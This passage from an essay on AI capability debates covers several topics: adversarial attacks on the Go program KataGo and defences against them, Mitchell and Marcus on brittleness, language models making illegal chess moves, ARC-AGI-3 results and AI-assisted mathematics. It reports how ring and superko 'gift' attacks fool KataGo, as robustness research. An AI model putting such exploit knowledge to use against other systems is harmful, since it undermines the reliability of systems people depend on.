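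### What the defences achieved

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first was one Wu had introduced in December 2022, when he began starting a small fraction of KataGo's practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions with rings in them. For the second, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained a new attacker against the result, and repeated this for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, the design behind modern language models, because Wu had suggested that convolution's local view of the board might cause the vulnerability.

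Each time, they trained new attackers against the defended program. The table gives the share of games the attackers won. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by their institute, FAR.AI. "Search" is the number of positions the defender examines per move. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 64 positions per move.

| Defended program | New attack | Search | Attacker wins |
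|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring, same attacker | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | ring, same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
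| Transformer network | ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. Wu's version of KataGo stopped losing to the original attacker altogether, and after nine rounds a separately trained attacker could hardly win once the defender searched deeply. But training that separate attacker took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program it beat. To a human player, most of the new attacks are minor variations on the old one. Wu says that KataGo now judges the vast majority of the old problem positions correctly, but that the underlying problem is still unsolved because there are too many combinations to cover with examples.

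The "gift" attack doesn't involve rings and instead exploits the superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier position. KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones as if it could take one back, but the rule blocks the recapture. KataGo trained under this rule, and its network has an input that marks the moves the rule forbids. The rule almost never changes the right move, which probably explains why the network learned to ignore it.

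So a closed world does not guarantee robust play even inside it. Go has all six properties that make a game closed, and Tseng and colleagues chose it as a favourable case, with few legal moves and a program far stronger than any human. The rules determine which positions can occur, but self-play visits only a tiny fraction of them. With convolution ruled out as the cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because playing only against an equal does little to make a program explore strange positions. An evenly matched opponent makes self-play efficient but may also leave gaps in what the program learns.

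This supports Mitchell on brittleness, but it makes the distinction between closed and open worlds less important than she and Marcus suggest. A program can fail wherever a situation is unlike its training, and a large enough game contains many such situations even if its rules never change. Openness makes the problem worse because unfamiliar situations arise without anyone looking for them, whereas in Go somebody had to search for them.

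### Is the first step always a fallacy?

Mitchell offers little argument that the first fallacy is a fallacy. Her paper relies on a few slogans, the comparison with a monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon, and the claim that common sense has always been the obstacle. The comparison is persuasive because we know how people reached the moon and that climbing trees was not a step towards it. Nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence, as Mitchell acknowledges when she likens AI to alchemy, so we can't tell whether success at Go is a step towards general intelligence. She also quotes the computer scientist Terry Winograd's remark that the alchemists' practical experience supplied the data for chemistry, which makes alchemy sound like a useful first step.

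She put the point more carefully in a talk in March 2021. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) summarises it as the view that narrow and general intelligence may differ significantly, and that advances in one may not apply to the other. This version is easier to defend because it leaves it to anyone who announces a first step towards general intelligence to prove it, without assuming they must be wrong.

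GPT-3 is a difficult case for Mitchell. Given a few examples of a task in its prompt, it could often do the task without retraining, an ability OpenAI called few-shot learning. The same network could translate, answer questions and unscramble words. Mitchell could reply that it relied on shortcuts, and sometimes it surely did. But it didn't have to start again for every task, as the Atari player did for every game. Her paper lists GPT-3 alongside Deep Blue, though by her book's own standard of transfer it was a different kind of advance.

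The paper leaves open how to tell real progress from false steps. The book's emphasis on transfer suggests testing whether a system that has learned one task needs less practice to learn a second. AlphaZero's chess network would fail this test because it used nothing learned from playing Go, although the engineers carried over a great deal, including the training method. But Dreyfus was criticizing researchers' belief that their field was inching forward, and one network's failure to transfer what it learned does not show that the field has stood still.

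At the same workshop, David Krakauer, the president of the Santa Fe Institute, objected to the standard itself. He defines intelligence as acquiring representations and rules that help solve problems, even in a narrow domain. By that definition AlphaGo is intelligent at Go and not an "idiot savant", but the definition gives no reason to expect AlphaGo's skill to transfer to other domains.

### Where Mitchell and Marcus differ

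Marcus and Mitchell both think game programs lack something that children have. Marcus wants engineers to build in more structure from the start, including representations of objects and causes. He has also long argued for building in a way to manipulate symbols, so that a system can apply a rule to things it has never encountered. Mitchell called forming and fluidly using concepts "the most important open problem in AI", and she thinks both depend on analogy. Her slides illustrate this with "walking a dog", a concept that people easily stretch to cover a jogger with a dog or somebody holding the lead from a car.

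The two positions overlap. In her 2021 paper, Mitchell also calls for the "core", perhaps innate, knowledge that infants have of space, time, causality and other agents, which is close to Marcus's list. The Schema Network could support either position, since its designers built in a representation of objects and it then learned rules that still held when the paddle moved.

Mitchell and Marcus differ on the role of the body in intelligence. The fourth fallacy Mitchell identifies is that intelligence is all in the brain. She cites evidence that abstract concepts rest on perception, movement and emotion, and suggests that machines may need bodies and a childlike development to acquire such concepts. Marcus's formula for cognition has no separate term for a body, which could enter only as a source of experience. A machine that gained common sense from text alone would therefore count against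 Mitchell's suggestion, while one that gained it with very little built-in structure would count against Marcus's view.

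## Later evidence from new games, mathematics and paid work

Marcus and Mitchell first made their arguments about programs that engineers had each built for a single game. Large language models instead learn to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, then get further training, and nobody designs them specifically for chess. Since 2025 Marcus has used games to argue against these models too, but in the opposite way.

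### Illegal moves at chess

In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (2025), Marcus argues that language models lack world models, which he defines as "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of some set of things. An ordinary chess program has a world model because it keeps a record of which piece is on which square and updates it after every move. Nobody can point to such a record inside ChatGPT. Marcus thinks this is why language models play openings well, using moves that appear in thousands of texts, but get lost by the middle of the game, when billions of positions are possible.

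ChatGPT correctly told Marcus that a queen cannot jump over a knight, but it made that move in a reader's game. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got OpenAI's o3 to play illegally after four moves in one game and six in another. Marcus finds this damning because the rules of chess have long been stable and every large model has surely been trained on them. He accepts one solid exception, a 2023 result in which researchers found a model of the board inside a network that played Othello.

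In 2018 Marcus held that success at chess proves little, and he now holds that failure at it proves a lot. Both can be true if playing legal chess is necessary for general intelligence but not sufficient. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of generally intelligent systems and 60% of narrow ones would play legally. Legal play would then multiply the odds that a system is general by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, and illegal play would multiply them by 0.05/0.40, or one eighth.

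But the 60% is that high only because engineers can build a program just for chess. Few narrow systems would play a game legally if nobody had built them for it. If the figure were 10%, legal play would multiply the odds by 9.5. So Marcus can't discount a language model's success at an unfamiliar game as heavily as he discounted AlphaZero's at chess.

Newer models still make many illegal moves. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) reports them in 74.7% of positions for GPT-3.5, 41.5% for GPT-4o and 33.8% for GPT-5. In positions unlike anything in the training data, the rate was at least 70% for all three, which fits Marcus's explanation. *ChessBench* (2026), a test by the engineer Benjamin Brumfield with a summary written by Claude, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus chose a legal move only 8% of the time. When given a list of the legal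 moves, it did so 73% of the time.

The summary attributes the failures to a poor internal model of the board. That probably explains most of them, but a player with the list only has to copy a move from it, so the remaining 27% must have some other cause. That cause may be a failure to follow instructions. *LLM CHESS* (2025) gives this as the reason for every loss by a group of models that never completed a game. AlphaZero and MuZero always received the list of legal moves, so this part of the test is harder for language models than it was for them. Both sets of figures predate GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

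### Games without instructions

Julian Togelius, who studies games and AI at New York University, and his colleagues made a related argument in a 2026 paper. According to NYU's summary, *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*, Togelius and his colleagues argue that language models do surprisingly badly at unfamiliar games, and that their successes at famous ones often depend on software that people wrote for that game. They propose that a general player should learn a new game in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours. They considered this far beyond current systems.

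ARC-AGI-3 is a smaller version of that test. The ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded, launched it in March 2026. It consists of short puzzle games on a coloured grid, and the player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting, without instructions. Every leading model scored below 1% at the launch, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% (Buntz, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, 2026). Six months later, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around it. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. By November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100%, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported.

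The two scores for GPT-6 Astra come from two "harnesses", the programs that send the game to the model and return its moves. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, while the other preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the difference between the scores as a reason to distrust the higher one, and adds that ARC Prize does not claim the model has general intelligence.

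The headline goes too far, since a harness that preserves reasoning still needs a model to do the reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* covers an earlier dispute over an OpenAI score, in which Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer can use. That standard seems right. Letting a model remember its own reasoning is different from giving it the game-specific software that Togelius and his colleagues complain about. Even the lower score is far above 0.50%.

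ARC Prize also reports that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact symbolic world models, wrote their mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for keeping track of them. At least for this model and these games, that contradicts Marcus's 2025 claim that language models never form proper world models of anything. It also supports his older view that a system needs such representations to cope with novelty. Some outside researchers build the same idea into their systems. Tycho, an entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, has a model write a runnable version of the game, test it against what has happened and plan with it. Its makers report a score of 100%, though on the public demonstration games.

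Mitchell had objected that each Atari-playing program started from scratch and failed when the paddle was moved. When the mathematician Steven Strogatz reminded her of this in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she replied that the Atari program was not a language model, and that she didn't know how to talk about transfer "when something's been trained on everything". ARC-AGI-3 avoids some of this difficulty because its designers invented new games and kept the test games off the public web. One model plays them all without retraining, which is much closer to what Mitchell asked for than anything AlphaZero did.

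The games are still closed worlds. Their designers fixed the rules and the goal in advance but didn't tell the player what they were. The games are also much smaller than the commercial video games Togelius and his colleagues have in mind.

### What kind of world mathematics is

Mathematics is harder to classify. In 2021 a reader of Mitchell's paper replied on an online forum that, by Moravec's paradox, mathematics and physics might turn out to be easy for machines, as chess and Go had. Another reader answered that chess and Go are finite games on a small board, whereas mathematics is open-ended.

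In the task of proving a statement that somebody has already written down, the rules of inference are fixed, nothing is hidden, and a proof is either valid or not. Lean, a programming language for proofs, checks every step by computer. It also serves as a perfect simulator, because it works out exactly what remains to be proved after each step. However, the task lacks a finite list of moves, because a proof can bring in any of infinitely many auxiliary statements or newly defined objects.

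DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in 2024, works without the list. It combines AlphaZero's method with a language model. The network proposes a limited number of next steps, Lean carries them out or rejects them, tree search follows the promising ones, and the network trains on the proofs that succeed. Proving a theorem involves no opponent, so AlphaProof could not practise by self-play. Instead, DeepMind had a language model translate about a million mathematics problems written in ordinary language into Lean. At that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, after people had translated them into Lean by hand. A separate geometry program solved a fourth, and the combined score was high enough for a silver medal.

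Two years later the results were far beyond school competitions. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which he had found with Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities verified it, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports. (Mathlib is a shared library of mathematics already written in Lean.)

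So the first reader guessed well, and the guess fits what Mitchell had written about mathematics. The second reader was right that mathematics is unbounded, but that didn't prevent AI from making progress in it. Go and mathematics differ enormously in size, but both have a definite goal and a reliable way to check each step.

Marcus responded two days after the announcement, in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026). He calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" and compares it to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, which he remembers as a special-purpose use of brute force that generalised to little else. His reasons for the comparison are that Alpöge guided the work for months, that the proof relied on Lean and more than two million lines of Mathlib, and that formal checking is straightforward in mathematics but difficult elsewhere.

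The first reason is the weakest. Alpöge did steer the work, but he gave Claude more of the credit than himself, as Singal (2026) notes in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman*. Marcus also complains that the proof was 250,000 pages long. A proof's length can make it hard for people to learn from, but doesn't make it less correct.

The Deep Blue comparison also has problems. Deep Blue was a chess machine, whereas Claude is a general language model that also writes software and answers questions about history. Marcus describes Lean as a symbolic solving system, but here it mainly checked steps that came from elsewhere, so its role was closer to that of the rules of chess than to Deep Blue's.

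Marcus's point about checking is much stronger, and it has the agreement of a prominent opponent, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky as expecting the methods to extend to "anything you can definitely test". Both men think success depends on reliable testing, but they disagree about how much can be reliably tested. Marcus has in mind biology, business and robotics, where a wrong answer may take years to show, while Yudkowsky has in mind AI research, where a researcher can train a new model and measure it.

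Mitchell had raised the same comparison as a question in July, before the Riemann proof. Talking to Strogatz about an older geometry problem that AI had solved, she wondered whether machines that surpass human mathematicians are on their way to surpassing everyone, or whether this is like 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess. She leaned towards the second view, because even physics has many questions that nobody has formulated well and that no proof could settle. Strogatz made a similar distinction within mathematics, between solving problems and building theories. Checking that a theory's proofs are valid doesn't establish whether its new concepts were worth defining.

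### Freelance projects and easy questions

Paid work lacks most of the properties of a closed world. It has no list of legal moves and no simulator of the client. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and people judge whether the result is at least as good as a professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. That figure is more than a year old and a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

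In a newer test, described in Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its staff. One of the six was GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. Its predecessor had already scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Models can evidently be nearly perfect at new games and hard mathematics and still fall short of an employer's standard for everyday work, as Marcus and Mitchell would expect.

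The finding that no model met the standard doesn't show how close the models came, though, or how fast they are improving, so it can't settle whether models get better at paid work as they get better in closed worlds. Even if they do, a common cause, such as larger models and more training, could be improving both without either helping the other.

Jobs are also more open than projects. A freelance client has already decided what to ask for and put it in a written brief. Mitchell told Strogatz that it is almost a fallacy to think a system that can do a job's tasks can do the job. She mentioned radiology, where Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted in 2016 that AI would take over within about five years. Ten years later there is a shortage of radiologists.

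Marcus had made a similar case earlier in the year in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, written with Quattrociocchi and Capraro. They argue that success on benchmarks isn't general intelligence, which requires flexibility when conditions and goals change. Some of their evidence is already dated. They cite studies from 2023 for the claim that AI can reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical job. They also discount AI's solutions to problems the mathematician Paul Erdős left unsolved, partly because some of those problems were merely obscure, an objection that doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis.

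Mitchell's main theme in 2026 has been the unevenness of AI models' abilities. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, she argues that a person's skill at one thing often predicts their skill at similar things, but a model may solve advanced mathematics and then get a school-level problem wrong. In one of her examples, researchers at Apple added an irrelevant remark about the size of some kiwis to a counting problem, and changes of this kind made several models much less accurate. She wants testers to vary their questions and check whether models still answer correctly.

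A model's score can drop on such tests even if the rewording doesn't confuse it. If a model has a 95% chance of answering each of four versions of a question correctly, independently of the others, it will get all four right only about 81% of the time (0.95^4 ≈ 0.81). A drop is therefore evidence of brittleness only if it is larger than chance would produce. The lower figure still matters to someone who wants to rely on the model, whatever its cause.

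### Game methods or text

These gains seem to have come both from the methods that worked in games and from pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from text. AlphaProof is the clearest case, because its language model generates possible steps from an infinite range, and search and trial-and-error training identify the ones that work. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment research together, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

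Pretraining probably accounts for most of the breadth of language models' abilities. Reinforcement learning alone had produced a separate specialist for every game, and GPT-3 could already do many different tasks before developers made much use of reinforcement learning on language models. Reinforcement learning then adds most where a computer can check the answer, as in programming, which Togelius and his colleagues describe as a kind of game with clear rules, definite goals and quick feedback from tests. This would explain why models have improved fastest at mathematics and code, but outsiders can't easily test the explanation because companies rarely publish what each stage of training adds.

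Marcus's 2019 forecast that people would come to see deep reinforcement learning as overrated runs until August 2029. He was right that the technique would not lead to general ability by itself and that it would become a widely used tool. His claim that it would not change the world looks doubtful now that it is a standard part of training models that prove famous theorems and write software. He could fairly reply that he was judging the technique as DeepMind used it then, without training on text.

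The approaches he thought researchers were neglecting, such as the study of how children learn, have not taken its place. Mitchell still wants more of that research. In a March interview, *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human* (Riley, 2026), she said that language models did not yet have the world models they need to deal with novelty. But she now calls herself agnostic on whether intelligence requires a body, and she told Strogatz in July that programming human psychology into machines had not succeeded the way learning from data had. She said "I never would've dreamed it" about how far training on human language and images had taken AI.
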